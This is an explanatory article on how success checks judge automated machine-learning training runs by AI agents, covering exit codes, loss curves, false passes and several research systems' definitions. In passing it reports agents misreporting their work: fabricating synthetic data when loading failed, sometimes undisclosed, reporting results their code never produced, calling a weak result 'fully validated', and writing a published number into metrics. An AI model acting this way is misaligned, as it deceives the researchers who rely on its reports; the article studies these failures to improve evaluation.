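# Deciding whether an automatically executed machine-learning experiment succeeded

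## Automated training runs and what a success check decides

A machine-learning experiment usually consists of running a program that trains a model and then measuring how well the model does. People used to write these programs, watch them run and judge the outcome themselves. AI agents, which are language models that write code, execute it and act on the output, now do much of that work. An agent can start more experiments than anyone will read through, so a rule, called the success check, has to label each run (one execution of a training program, from launch to exit or timeout) a success or a failure.

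The usual criteria for success are easy to check: the program finished without errors, the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) fell, and there is a file of saved weights. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defined success for its automated research system in roughly these terms. The label matters because developers publish the share of successful runs as a measure of what their system can do, and agents build their next experiment on the runs that passed.

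### One run, from request to verdict

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), a technical report from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University on a model for machine-learning engineering, traces one failed run from start to finish. The task was to classify brain MRI scans. The agent sent a Python program it had written, with the location of the data, a request for one GPU (the kind of processor most models train on) and a timeout of 3,600 seconds. A server saved the program as a file, picked an idle machine and started the program there in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory, files and network.

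The run lasted 11.88 seconds. On line 151, the program passed an option called "label_smoothing" to a loss function in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. The function does not have that option, so Python stopped with an error before any training began, and the process ended with exit code 1. The sandbox returned a record with status "failed", no score, no predictions file, and a log whose last lines pointed to line 151. It did not run the separate scoring program because there were no predictions to score.

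The exit code is a number that every process returns when it ends. *Exit Status*, a page in GNU's manual for the Bash shell, defines zero as success and any other value, up to 255, as failure, so different values can signal different kinds of failure. If a fatal signal with number N ends the process, Bash records 128 + N, so a run that Linux kills with signal 9 for using too much memory typically shows up as 137. The convention isn't specific to machine learning, so a program that loads its data and reaches its last line without training a model also exits with zero, unless its author wrote it to do otherwise.

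The exit status was enough for the brain-scan run, but other runs need more. The sandbox in *Frontis-MA1* distinguishes six outcomes: an empty program file, a crash, a timeout, a clean exit without a predictions file, a predictions file that the scoring program cannot read, and completion with a score. Exit status alone would count a run that exits cleanly without writing predictions as a success. Even a completed run can be hard to judge. One scored 0.9991. If that metric has a maximum of 1, as accuracy does, an excellent model would get this score on an easy task, but a poor model might also get it if the answers had leaked into its training data. The sandbox would report "completed" in either case.

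Some systems try to catch crashes before the real run starts. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a framework that runs experiments around the clock and requires a short dry run, typically two training steps, before every real launch. Such a dry run would have exposed the faulty option on line 151, but two steps are far too few to show whether the model learns anything.

### The training loop

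Had the brain-scan program got past line 151, it would have entered a loop that nearly all deep-learning programs share. Calvin University's *MNIST with PyTorch*, a course notebook, runs the loop on a small scale: a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, in this case about 100,000 numbers that start out random. Training repeats five steps:

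1. Take a batch of examples, here 32 images with their correct labels.
2. Make a prediction: pass the images through the network, which gives each of the ten digits a probability.
3. Compute the loss, a single number for how bad the predictions were.
4. Compute the gradient g, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
5. Move every weight a little way against its gradient: w ← w − η·g.

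The factor η is the learning rate, a small positive number the programmer chooses. With η = 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.48. The notebook trains on 800 images, so one pass through them (an epoch) takes 25 batches. It runs 100 epochs, which makes 2,500 updates.

The loss in this program is cross-entropy. For one image it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct digit. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. An untrained network should give each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, so a ten-class run should start with a loss near −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Programs average the loss over many batches and log it during training, and the logged values make up the loss curve.

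The notebook holds 200 further images back and never updates the weights on them. Its log shows why:

| Epoch | Training loss | Held-out loss | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.039 | 1.650 | 44.5% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 0.234 | 0.500 | 94.4% | 87.0% |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.548 | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| 99 | 0.007 | 0.697 | 100.0% | 89.5% |

From epoch 10 on, the training loss keeps falling towards zero, while the loss on the held-out images rises by about 40%. By the end, the network typically gives the right digit a probability of about 99% on training images and about 50% (as a geometric average) on held-out images. Held-out accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy only counts mistakes (21 of the 200 images at the end), whereas cross-entropy also grows when the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The two losses diverge because a network with 100,000 weights can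 more or less memorise 800 images, and the training loss measures how well it has done so, not because of a bug.

This is the reason for keeping test data apart from training data. A test metric is a score computed on data that played no part in training, and it is the number that bears on how the model will do with new examples. (Practitioners often call held-out data "validation" data when they use it to monitor training or choose between models, and keep a separate test set for the end.)

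Many programs also save a checkpoint, which is a file containing the model's weights and sometimes the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that updates those weights. A checkpoint lets someone resume the training or use the model later. The notebook doesn't save one, so its model's weights are lost when the session closes.

### Four things that "success" can mean

An automated training run can succeed in four senses: the program finished, the model's weights changed to fit the data better, the code implements the intended method, and the result supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. People easily assume that one implies the next, but each can hold without the one after it.

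A program can finish without usefully training the model. In one exercise in the Calvin University notebook, students find a learning rate so low that the loss barely falls in 100 epochs. At that rate, the program still makes all 2,500 updates and exits with status zero, but the final network is not much better than the random one it started from.

A model can train well even when the code implements a method other than the one specified. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), which deals with auditing research agents, describes a recurring failure in which the code runs correctly but the implementation and the reported evaluation drift from the original specification. Wu and colleagues concede that their own system may simplify or degrade parts of a design without notice when the design is too demanding. They scored fidelity, meaning how closely the code implements the method described, separately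 from whether the code ran. Language-model judges gave the system 3.84 for fidelity on a scale from 1 to 5 when it was reproducing published methods, the easiest case to specify.

Evaluation code can depart from the plan too. In *XStack*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite 20 published machine-learning repositories for a different software library and different chips, so that each would still reach its known result. One repository, minGPT, trains a small language model to add two-digit numbers and tests it on 500 sums it has not seen. One agent's version evaluated the model on its training data instead. The model may well have trained, and the evaluation produced a score, but that score did not measure performance on unseen sums.

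Finally, faithful code can produce a result that doesn't support the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, lists some of the ways this happens. The claim may rest on a weak baseline, on a run that nobody can reproduce, or on a result picked afterwards from many attempts. For the digit classifier, which has 200 held-out images, a claim that some change "improved accuracy from 89.0% to 89.5%" would rest on one image, even if the code were correct. The write-up can also misreport the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 attempts by agents at whole research projects and found reports containing results that the agent's code had not generated and describing methods that, judging by the logs, the agent had never used. In one of the Cai and colleagues cases, an agent got a text-generation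 score far below the published one and called its work "fully validated".

Outsiders often lack the means to check whether a run succeeded. Code was public for 83% of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

A single run should be judged by whether its implementation is correct, meaning that its program does the training and evaluation its user intended. Otherwise the run is faulty, whether or not it crashes. The exit status, loss curve and weights file directly show only whether the program finished and the model trained, so a success check based on them uses those facts as evidence about the implementation. Whether a result supports a conclusion depends on factors outside the run, such as the baseline and the number of earlier attempts.

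### The success check as a diagnostic test

Like a medical test, a success check can err in two ways. A doctor infers a disease from a marker in the blood, but the marker is sometimes present without the disease or absent with it. Similarly, a success check can accept a faulty run (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail).

Robotics has the same pair of errors. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has carried out an instruction. The paper uses "phantom success" for credit given to a robot that did not fulfil the instruction, and "silent failure" for credit withheld from a robot that did. A person can settle these cases by reading the instruction and looking at a picture of the scene, but a training run offers no such picture. False passes in training runs come from silent faults, which are errors in code, data or configuration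 that change the result without stopping the run. Finding one usually requires reading the code.

A badly placed threshold is enough to cause a false fail. The published description of makemore, another repository in *XStack*, gives a loss of about 1.92. Cai and colleagues ran the unmodified code eight times and got an average loss of 1.989 with a standard deviation of 0.017, which puts 1.92 about four standard deviations below the average. A check that required 1.92 would have rejected the unmodified code, so they set the limit at 2.023, two standard deviations above their average. Any check that requires a weights file would also wrongly fail the digit notebook, which trains exactly as its author intended but saves nothing.

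The probability that a passing run is correct depends on how often the check fails correct runs, how often it passes faulty ones, and what share of all runs are correct. Suppose an agent launches 100 runs, 40 of them correct, and the check passes 95% of the correct runs and 60% of the faulty ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Faulty runs | 36 | 24 | 60 |
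| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The check passes 74 runs, of which only 38, or 51%, are correct. Reading the 74% pass rate as the agent's success rate would nearly double the true figure of 40%. Estimating the true rate from the pass rate requires an estimate of both of the check's error rates. A pass raises the chance that a run is correct only from 40% to 51%. A rejection is far more informative here, since 24 of the 26 rejected runs are faulty.

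The check is weak almost entirely because it passes too many faulty runs. Passing 30% of faulty runs instead of 60% would raise the share of correct runs among the passes to 68%, while passing every correct run instead of 95% of them would raise it only to 53%.

Those rates are invented, but Cai and colleagues found something similar. Seven agents each attempted the 20 repositories, making 140 attempts. A grading program reran each result on a fresh machine and compared one number with a target that the agents never saw, a much stricter check than whether the loss fell. In the first round, 58 attempts reached the target. Two language-model judges then examined the code and logs behind those attempts and rejected 28, leaving 30, or 52% of the 58. Over both rounds of the benchmark, the rejected results included the minGPT version tested on its own training data and a program that wrote the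 published number into its metrics beside the number it had obtained.

The judges rejected some results for reasons other than faulty training. One judge looked for cheating, such as reading files left by another session, and in the second round 21 of the 28 rejections were for breaking a rule about which files the agent could change. The judges are themselves a success check, so they can also be wrong. Cai and colleagues reviewed many of the rejections by hand and found them sound, which suggests that false fails were uncommon. Reviewing rejections cannot reveal false passes, which would be among the results the judges accepted.

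## How research systems have defined a successful run

Wu and colleagues built the Medical AI Scientist to carry out clinical AI research. One part proposes an idea, another writes and runs the experiment, and a third drafts the paper. To report how often the experiments worked, they needed a success check that would fit tasks as different as grading eye disease, restoring endoscopy video and predicting risk from health records. They gave two slightly different definitions of success.

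### Two definitions in one paper

In the methods section, a run succeeds if it finishes without errors, its training loss decreases monotonically (it never rises from one logged value to the next), and it produces valid weights and quantitative test results. In the results section, the run must finish and produce valid weight files, its loss must have "a decreasing trajectory", and its gradients must not explode. Gradients explode when they grow so large that an update moves the weights far from any useful values. The loss then usually jumps or becomes NaN (not a number).

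A run can pass one version and fail the other. Suppose a program logs losses of 0.90, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.41 over four epochs, saves its weights and exits cleanly without testing the model. It succeeds under the results-section version because the loss fell overall, but it fails under the methods-section version both because the loss rose from 0.62 to 0.64 and because there is no test result. The clause about exploding gradients makes less difference, since a run with that problem would rarely show a steadily falling loss.

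Even the stricter version leaves much to the evaluator's judgment. The run above would pass the loss criterion if the program logged only every second epoch (0.90, then 0.64), or if the evaluator first averaged neighbouring values (0.76, 0.63, 0.525). Wu and colleagues specify neither a logging interval nor a smoothing rule. Loss curves usually have some small rises, so pass rates of around 90% suggest that the evaluators read "monotonically" loosely or that the programs logged coarse averages.

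"Valid" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the weights file exists, that it loads, or that the numbers in it are finite. There is also no minimum test score, so a useless network could meet both definitions. For example, one of the paper's tasks is to sort retinal photographs into five grades of diabetic retinopathy. A network that gave every photograph the most common grade would still have a test accuracy to report, and its loss would have fallen while it learned how common each grade was.

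### What the success rates measure

Wu and colleagues built their test set from 57 published papers, three for each of 19 tasks. They made three cases from each paper, one for each of the system's modes. In reproduction mode, the system gets instructions derived from the paper and implements the paper's method. In literature-based innovation mode, it gets reference papers and a dataset and must devise its own method. In open-ended mode, it gets only the task and the data. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro received the same inputs and wrote their code without the surrounding system.

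The generated programs ran in a fixed Docker environment, a software package that behaves the same way on different machines. Wu and colleagues used random subsets of the datasets to save time. People then judged whether each run had succeeded, but the paper does not report how many people judged the runs or how often they agreed.

| Mode | Medical AI Scientist | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
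| Reproduction | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Literature-based innovation | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Open-ended | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

All nine rates match a whole number of successes out of 57. If each rate covers 57 runs, the system's 0.91 and 0.93 would be 52 and 53 successful runs, only one run apart. Its lead over the two baselines is mostly much larger.

The comparison with GPT-5 mainly tests the system built around the model, because the Medical AI Scientist also runs on general-purpose models such as GPT-5. The system collects existing code and medical software libraries before it writes anything, and one of its agents compares the observed behaviour with the intended design and sends back corrections. Some of the baselines' failures came from badly configured software environments, where this kind of help should matter most.

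The number of tries each system had is less clear. Wu and colleagues call their measure "first-run" success, but they credit the high rates partly to iterative refinement and describe the baselines as getting stuck in debugging loops, so some repair evidently came before the run they scored. If the Medical AI Scientist had more repair attempts than the baselines, part of its lead comes from those extra attempts.

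The pattern across modes would be odd if the rates measured research ability. Gemini-2.5-Pro did worst when it had a published method to follow and best when it had only a task and some data. GPT-5 also had its highest rate in open-ended mode. One plausible explanation is that a model with no prescribed method can pick a simple one that is likely to run. Choosing a simple method doesn't count against a run under either definition of success.

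Training on subsets probably also made passing easier. Shorter runs have less time to hit a limit, and a network can memorise a small training set more easily, which lowers the training loss. Using subsets also meant that Wu and colleagues could not rely on published results as a reference. Every method in reproduction mode had a published result, but a model trained on part of the data may fall short of it even if its code is correct.

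### Fidelity as a separate score

Neither definition compares the program with the plan it was supposed to implement. The separate fidelity score, which Wu and colleagues confusingly also called "experimental success", measured how well the two matched. The two language-model judges read anonymised outputs and looked for the method's core new components in the code. On the same scale, they also scored completeness, meaning whether the pipeline had all its stages, from preparing the data to training, testing and logging.

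Mean fidelity was 3.84 in reproduction mode, 3.67 in literature-based innovation mode and 3.72 in open-ended mode. Completeness was higher than fidelity in every mode, at 4.30, 4.12 and 4.09 respectively. If the two scales are comparable, the programs included the standard parts of a training pipeline more reliably than the parts that made the method new.

In open-ended mode, the system matched the GPT baseline on fidelity and completeness, while Gemini-2.5-Pro scored well below both, at 2.84 and 3.18 respectively. But the system's success rate in that mode was 0.86, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5. By these measures, the system's extra components got more programs to run but did not make them more faithful to their plans.

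Wu and colleagues report fidelity only as an average, though the share of *passing* runs that were faithful would be more useful. In reproduction mode the standard deviation was 0.49, so most programs probably scored between 3 and 4.5. That looks more like moderate departures in many programs than complete failure in a few. A score of 3 could mean a missing loss term or a missing core idea, depending on how the judges used the scale, and there are no human scores to calibrate them against.

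Wu and colleagues acknowledge that demanding designs may lead the system to simplify or degrade components. Silent simplification lowers fidelity but can also raise the success rate, because a program without its hardest component has less code that can crash, and its model is often easier to train. Wu and colleagues add that overly intricate designs make execution unstable, so the simplification is most likely in the runs that would otherwise have failed.

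### What other systems count as success

Systems also check whether a run succeeded to decide what to do next. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares research agents, describes two well-known examples. The AI Scientist (2024) first generates a batch of ideas, then tries each one separately, with a limited number of retries. AIDE (2025) keeps its programs in a tree and alternates between improving the best one and debugging those that failed. AIDE therefore uses a run's label to decide whether to repair the program or build on it.

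*MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide whether a run succeeded. The system consists of cooperating agents that write machine-learning code for tables, images, text and other data. After each run, one agent reads the output and the log, including any error messages, and either accepts the result or starts another round of coding, up to a maximum number of rounds. A model that reads the log can detect problems that the exit status doesn't show, such as a warning that half of the images failed to load. But it can also miss the warning, and if the program never printed one, the model has no evidence of the problem.

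Fang and colleagues used a different check for the success rate they published. A scoring program compared each set of predictions, line by line, with answers the agents never saw. Any departure from the required format counted as a failure, but the check set no minimum score. MLZero produced valid results in 92.0% of 75 attempts, three on each of 25 datasets. On a dataset of cellphone prices, several agents' valid results had a negative R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average price. DS-Agent got −1.94, whereas MLZero got 0.46.

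Fang and colleagues also tested MLZero on 21 competitions from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. There, "success" meant a non-trivial submission with a non-zero score. AIDE's success rate was 81% on the competitions and 25.3% on the 25 datasets, and a summary could include either figure as "AIDE's success rate". The change of definition explains at most part of the gap, because the competition data was already organized, while the datasets were raw.

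### Repairs and replacements

Gu, Yu and Wen (2026) counted an attempt by *SAGE-Loop*, their system for building models for tabular data, as successful if it completed all required stages and produced valid outputs within its computing limits. A successful attempt could include several crashed programs, as long as the system repaired or replaced the faulty code on its own. SAGE-Loop completed all five attempts on each of seven datasets.

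Gu and colleagues also measured what a stricter check would change. They collected 240 failed pieces of generated code, 40 on each of six datasets, and allowed GPT-4o mini, a small language model, one call to replace or repair each. They counted how many of the new programs ran and gave valid outputs, and then how many of those also did about as well as a simple reference model, or better, on test data that had stayed sealed until then. For classification, the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks examples, could be at most 0.01 below the reference model's. For regression, the error could be at most 2% above the reference model's.

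| What GPT-4o mini received | Ran with valid outputs | Also met the reference |
|---|---|---|
| The original task, to start afresh | 124 | 108 |
| The failed code and a generic message | 99 | 82 |
| The failed code and the type of error | 94 | 74 |
| The failed code and a detailed diagnosis | 113 | 87 |

Across the four conditions, 79 of the 430 programs that ran (18%) fell short of the reference. The share was about half on the Adult dataset and zero on two others. Some of the 79 may not be faulty, since a correctly coded idea can make predictions worse. A program that meets the reference may still contain an error.

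The stricter check also weakens one of the paper's findings. When success meant that the program ran, a detailed diagnosis beat a generic message by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.2), and this is the comparison given in the abstract. When success meant that the program met the reference, the gain was 2.1 points (95% interval −2.5 to 6.7), which is compatible with no benefit. Starting afresh did best by both measures.

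In *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe CellForge, a system that designs and trains models to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. In each run, CellForge has up to five tries to get its training code working. If it still has no trainable model, Tang and colleagues leave that run out of the results and start a new one, so that their averages always cover three completed runs. The averages therefore show how good CellForge's models are when it produces one, but not how many runs it had to start, which affects the computing cost.

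In CellForge, by Tang and colleagues, a person confirms before any GPU job starts that the training script matches the approved research plan and follows the computing centre's rules. If it doesn't, CellForge has to generate the script again. Success checks rarely include this safeguard. It can catch code that departs from the plan or breaks the rules before it uses any GPU time, but someone has to read the script before every launch and spot the discrepancy.

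### Counting steps

A research agent may run a hundred experiments on one task, so a benchmark can also score the individual steps. In a February 2026 version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues gave each agent a budget of 100 steps, each consisting of a change to the code and an experiment to test it. They reported two rates:

- step success rate = steps with valid results and no errors ÷ steps the agent executed
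- step completion rate = steps the agent executed ÷ steps in the budget

The second rate, the share of budgeted steps executed, was essential for comparing two systems with the same step success rate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and The AI Scientist running on GPT-5 both had a rate of 0.83. But Claude Code executed only 7% of its steps, often because the model ended the run early, while The AI Scientist executed all of them. For every 100 budgeted steps, Claude Code therefore produced about 6 valid results, compared with about 83 for The AI Scientist.

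In the May 2026 version, Zou and colleagues used a single "valid step ratio", the share of all 100 steps that ended without an execution error, a timeout or a breach of the task's constraints. AIDE had the highest ratio of six agents, at 0.89, although it had the lowest step success rates in February (0.64 and 0.66 with two different models). In the May version, the agents shared the same code editor and experiment runner, they used a newer model, and there were 18 tasks instead of 8. How often an agent's runs succeed evidently depends on much more than the agent's strategy.

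The valid step ratio also predicted an agent's final performance poorly. The second version of The AI Scientist had the lowest ratio, 0.73, but the best average improvement on test data. Over all 324 attempts, the rank correlation between the ratio and the final improvement was 0.086, too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.12). This calculation pools tasks that differed greatly in how much improvement was possible, which could hide a stronger relationship within each task. Still, an agent that tries bolder changes may well crash more often and also find better methods.

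A step can count as valid even if it leaves the experiment unchanged. In the February tests, AIDE sometimes wrote new components that the rest of the program never used. This code runs without errors and produces a valid score, but the score measures the old method. On two of the eight tasks, AIDE's best result matched the baseline to four decimal places, as one would expect if the changes had no effect.

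An even simpler rule is to search the log for the line that reports the metric and treat the run as a crash if that line is missing. This would suit a loop such as Autoresearch, which needs one number from each run because it keeps a change only if the validation score improves. However, a program that trained correctly but printed its score in an unexpected format would look the same as one that ran out of memory. FML-bench reduces this risk by using separate software to convert each repository's output to a standard form.

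The rules compare as follows:

| System or rule | Signal of success | Who or what judges | Retries | Treatment of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI Scientist, Wu and colleagues | Clean finish, falling loss, valid weights; test results in one version | People | Some repair beforehand, amount unclear | They lower the success rate |
| MLZero, Fang and colleagues | During work: output and log. For the published rate: predictions in a valid format | A language model, then a scoring program | Up to a maximum number of rounds | They lower the success rate |
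| SAGE-Loop, Gu and colleagues | All stages complete, valid outputs | Automatic checks | Repair or replacement of failed code | Only failures the system cannot fix lower the rate |
| CellForge, Tang and colleagues | A trainable model | The coding agent, from runtime feedback; a person reviews the script before launch | Up to five attempts | New attempts replace them in the results |
| FML-bench, May version, Zou and colleagues | A valid result, with no error, timeout or breach of constraints | The benchmark's software | Each retry uses up a step | They lower the valid step ratio |
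| Metric-line rule | A line in the log with the metric | A text search | Depends on the loop | The loop treats them as crashes |

The same agent could have considerably different success rates under different definitions. For example, an agent that crashes on its first try and then repairs the error would have a perfect record under SAGE-Loop's rule and a valid step ratio of 0.5 in FML-bench.

### The case for simple criteria

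Exit status, loss and weights files are popular criteria for practical reasons. They don't require a reference score, and they mean roughly the same thing for a video model as for a model of health records. Wu and colleagues had 19 tasks with different kinds of data and different metrics, and in two of their three modes the system was supposed to invent a method, so nobody could know in advance what score a correct implementation should get.

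A program can check an exit status, a log and a directory listing in seconds. By contrast, Cai and colleagues ran the unmodified makemore code eight times to set a single threshold, and Gu and colleagues had to train reference models and keep test data sealed. An agent that launches hundreds of experiments could run only half as many if each check took as much computing time as the experiment itself.

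Crashes have been common enough to be worth catching. Fang and colleagues sorted the failures of several systems across 46 datasets, and AIDE failed on 47.8% of them. In the largest group of failures, on 28.2% of the datasets, the model invented features of a software library, a mistake much like the option that stopped the brain-scan program on line 151. Recognising this kind of failure doesn't require a reference result, and the error message usually shows where to start fixing it.

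A crude check can be good enough for comparing systems, as long as it makes errors at a similar rate for each. The gap between 0.91 and 0.40 in reproduction mode very probably reflects a real difference in the systems' ability to get programs to run. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because a system that simplifies difficult designs more often than the others will get more false passes.

Checking for crashes becomes less useful as agents get better at writing code that runs. *The FM Agent* (2025) describes a system that produced valid submissions 96.89% of the time on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. At that rate, a check for valid submissions rejects about 3 attempts in 100 and misses any faults that leave the submission valid in the other 97. The paper also compares systems by the medals their submissions would have earned.

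## What it shows that a program finished without errors

Machine-learning programs written by agents often crash or run out of time. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict what such a program will print when it runs. The training set held the outcomes of 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 Kaggle competitions. Of these, 52.3% crashed, 7.0% hit the time limit or stopped on an interrupt, and 40.7% finished cleanly. Checking only the exit status would therefore reject about three in five programs, and it takes little compute because a failing program usually crashes within seconds.

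The share of programs that finish without errors depends heavily on the models and the tasks. The agents in *MLE-World* ran on open-weight models with 4 to 122 billion parameters, which are weaker than the best available. Of the programs, 41.6% were attempts to debug an earlier one, so one persistent error could produce several crashes. On four image competitions that Ko and colleagues left out, only 2% to 12% of executions finished without errors and produced a submission.

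A run without errors didn't always produce a usable result either. Of the 202,408 runs that finished without errors, at least 8,846 (4.4%) had no valid validation score, and at least 3,327 wrote no submission file.

### What produces a non-zero exit status

Python raises an exception when it cannot carry out an instruction. If no part of the program catches the exception, Python prints the error and ends the process with status 1. The crashes in *MLE-World* came mainly from these kinds of exception:

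| Exception | Share of crashes | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| ValueError | 28.0% | An argument of the right type with an unacceptable value, such as two lists of different lengths |
| TypeError | 14.1% | An argument of the wrong type, or an option the function doesn't have |
| NameError | 9.8% | A variable that the program never defined |
| KeyError | 8.5% | A missing column or dictionary entry |
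| SyntaxError | 8.2% | Text that isn't valid Python |
| AttributeError | 8.0% | A method that the object doesn't have |
| RuntimeError | 5.9% | Various, including many PyTorch errors |
| FileNotFoundError | 4.0% | A wrong path |
| Other | 13.4% | |

Running out of memory can end a program in two ways. If PyTorch tries to allocate more GPU memory than is free, it raises an exception, and the log shows which line caused it. If the machine runs out of system memory, Linux may kill the process with signal 9, which leaves no error message from Python. In a timeout, the sandbox stops the program from outside, even though no Python error has occurred. If it uses signal 9, Bash records exit code 137, the same as for a memory kill, so the sandbox has to record separately which limit the run hit.

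The exit status also has to come from the right process. Agents often start training with a command such as `python train.py | tee log.txt`, which uses `tee` to show the output and save a copy. By default, Bash reports the exit status of `tee`, so the command returns zero even if the training crashed. Similarly, if a background thread raises an uncaught exception, Python prints the error, but the main program continues and may exit with zero.

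Wrong numbers usually raise no exception. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 physics papers. In one task, the code left out a factor of *i*, the imaginary unit, and an entire array of results became NaN. In another, the code skipped a reordering step before a Fourier transform. This shifted a simulated laser pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, and the intensities in the output window fell to nearly zero. In a third, the scripts ran to the end and produced no output.

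A correct program can also be marked as failed because of its exit status. Ko and colleagues found programs that timed out in one run and finished cleanly in another. Before counting outcomes, they removed failures caused by the environment, such as other jobs competing for the GPU or a broken network connection. A program can also train and test a model properly, save everything, and then crash while drawing a chart. Rerunning the program often corrects the first kind of false failure, and checking the saved files corrects the second. Rerunning usually won't expose a faulty program that exits cleanly, because it will exit cleanly again.

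### A data loader that falls back to random data

A program can catch an exception and continue. This is good practice when the program has a sensible alternative, such as trying a download again. It is dangerous when the alternative changes the experiment. Suppose an agent has to train a network that sorts retinal photographs into five grades of disease, and it writes this loader:

```python
def load(path, n):
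    try:
        d = np.load(path)
        return d["images"], d["grades"]
    except Exception:
        print("Warning: using placeholder data")
        return np.random.rand(n, 64, 64), np.random.randint(0, 5, n)
```

The folder name in the path has a typing error, so neither the training file nor the test file loads. The program calls the loader once for 800 training images and once for 200 test images, and gets random pixels with random grades both times. The run then meets every condition in the two definitions that Wu and colleagues used:

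| Condition | What happens | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | The `except` branch handles the missing files, and the program exits with zero | Yes |
| Falling training loss | The loss starts near −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 and falls as the network memorises the 800 random grades | Yes, about as smoothly as in many correct runs |
| No exploding gradients | The random pixels lie between 0 and 1, like those of properly scaled photographs | Yes |
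| Valid weights | The file loads, and its numbers are finite | Yes |
| Quantitative test results | The program reports an accuracy of about 20% | Yes, because there is no minimum |

Without the `try` block, the same typo would have stopped the program within seconds, with the mistyped path in the error message, and fixing it would have taken a minute. Because the loader catches the error, someone may never find the typo.

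A careful reader might notice that 20% is what guessing would give, but small changes to the example would hide this clue. If only the training file were missing, the program would test the network on real photographs. A network that happened to favour the most common grade would then score that grade's share of the photographs, which could be 70%. If the fallback also reset the random seed to a fixed number, and the training and test sets were the same size, the test set would be an exact copy of the training set and accuracy would approach 100%.

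However, the loss condition would probably catch a loader that made new random data for every batch, because the network would have nothing to memorise and the loss would settle at about 1.61.

*GenoMAS* (2025), a paper on agents that analyse gene-activity data, describes an agent that made up clinical records for a study of atherosclerosis when it could not read the real ones. The agent labelled a random 40% of the samples as patients, gave everyone a random sex and a random age between 40 and 80, and joined this table to the real gene measurements. The system checked the labels only for whether their distribution was too lopsided to use, so the 40:60 split passed and the system saved the data as usable. The agent did record in a note that the clinical data was synthetic and for testing only.

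*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that when downloads failed, Earth-science agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. The developers now ban synthetic substitutes and require any tool that cannot reach its source to return an explicit failure stating what is missing. A program also scans the agents' code for this pattern and stops the run if it finds it. It has already stopped at least one run.

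Whether an agent discloses the substitution depends partly on its instructions. Under the original instructions in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), agents were not to ask for clarification, and incomplete work counted as failure. Agents used synthetic data without disclosing it in 13 of 63 runs. Without the pressure to finish, this fell to 2 of 63, although agents generated synthetic data almost as often. Disclosure helps anyone who reads the report or log, including a language-model judge such as MLZero's, but the exit status is zero whether or not the agent discloses the substitution.

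### Trial runs and broken evaluation code

Many agents make a short trial run before a long one. The trial run can also finish without errors and print a score, so a system that checks only for these can mistake it for the full experiment.

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write their own evaluation code and then run up to 50 experiments on a GPU cluster. In one task, forecasting road traffic, some leaderboard scores came from trial runs on 10 test cases instead of the full 6,034.

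The same thing happened when the system trained small language models. They were scored in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Full 20-minute runs scored between 0.98 and 1.21, while trial runs scored about 8.0. A model that guesses evenly among the 256 possible values of a byte scores log₂ 256 = 8, so the trial scores came from practically untrained models. A good design that had only had its trial run would therefore rank below a mediocre one that had finished training. The agent that planned the experiments noticed that trial and full-run scores were mixed together and wrote a warning in its notes.

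A bug in the evaluation code can spoil the results of many experiments at once. GPT-5.1-mini, the weakest model that Hogan and colleagues tried, ran 33 language-model experiments and got no usable results because it converted training loss to bits per byte incorrectly. For a model that predicts one byte at a time, the correct conversion is to divide the loss by ln 2, so a loss of 0.67 is about 0.97 bits per byte. The agent's programs reported values from zero to infinity. Some of the 33 models may have trained well, but nobody could tell which. The agent diagnosed the problem in its notes only after it had used up its budget.

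Another bug affected a task in which agents had to write faster versions of standard GPU operations. The evaluation code compared each new version's output with a trusted one using PyTorch's `allclose` function. This function accepts an output x as close enough to a reference r if

|x − r| ≤ a + b·|r|

for two small tolerances a and b. The code passed the new output in the place of the reference, so the allowed error grew with the output under test. Hogan and colleagues write that this made the check "trivially permissive". With PyTorch's default b of 0.00001, a swap would hardly matter, so the tolerance was presumably much looser. With b = 1, for example, the swapped test would accept an output a thousand times too large. A second agent, whose job was to criticise the evaluation code, found the bug before the experiments began.

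Crashes were much easier to count. In the language-model task, 17 of the 45 experiments by GPT-5.2 (38%) produced no valid metrics, even though the system could try to repair each failed experiment twice. The main causes were failures of `torch.compile` (a PyTorch feature that speeds up training), bugs in the surrounding code, and options that a new PyTorch version had removed. Claude Opus 4.6 had only one such failure in 37 experiments. GPT-5.2's failure rate was 55% on a task about electricity.

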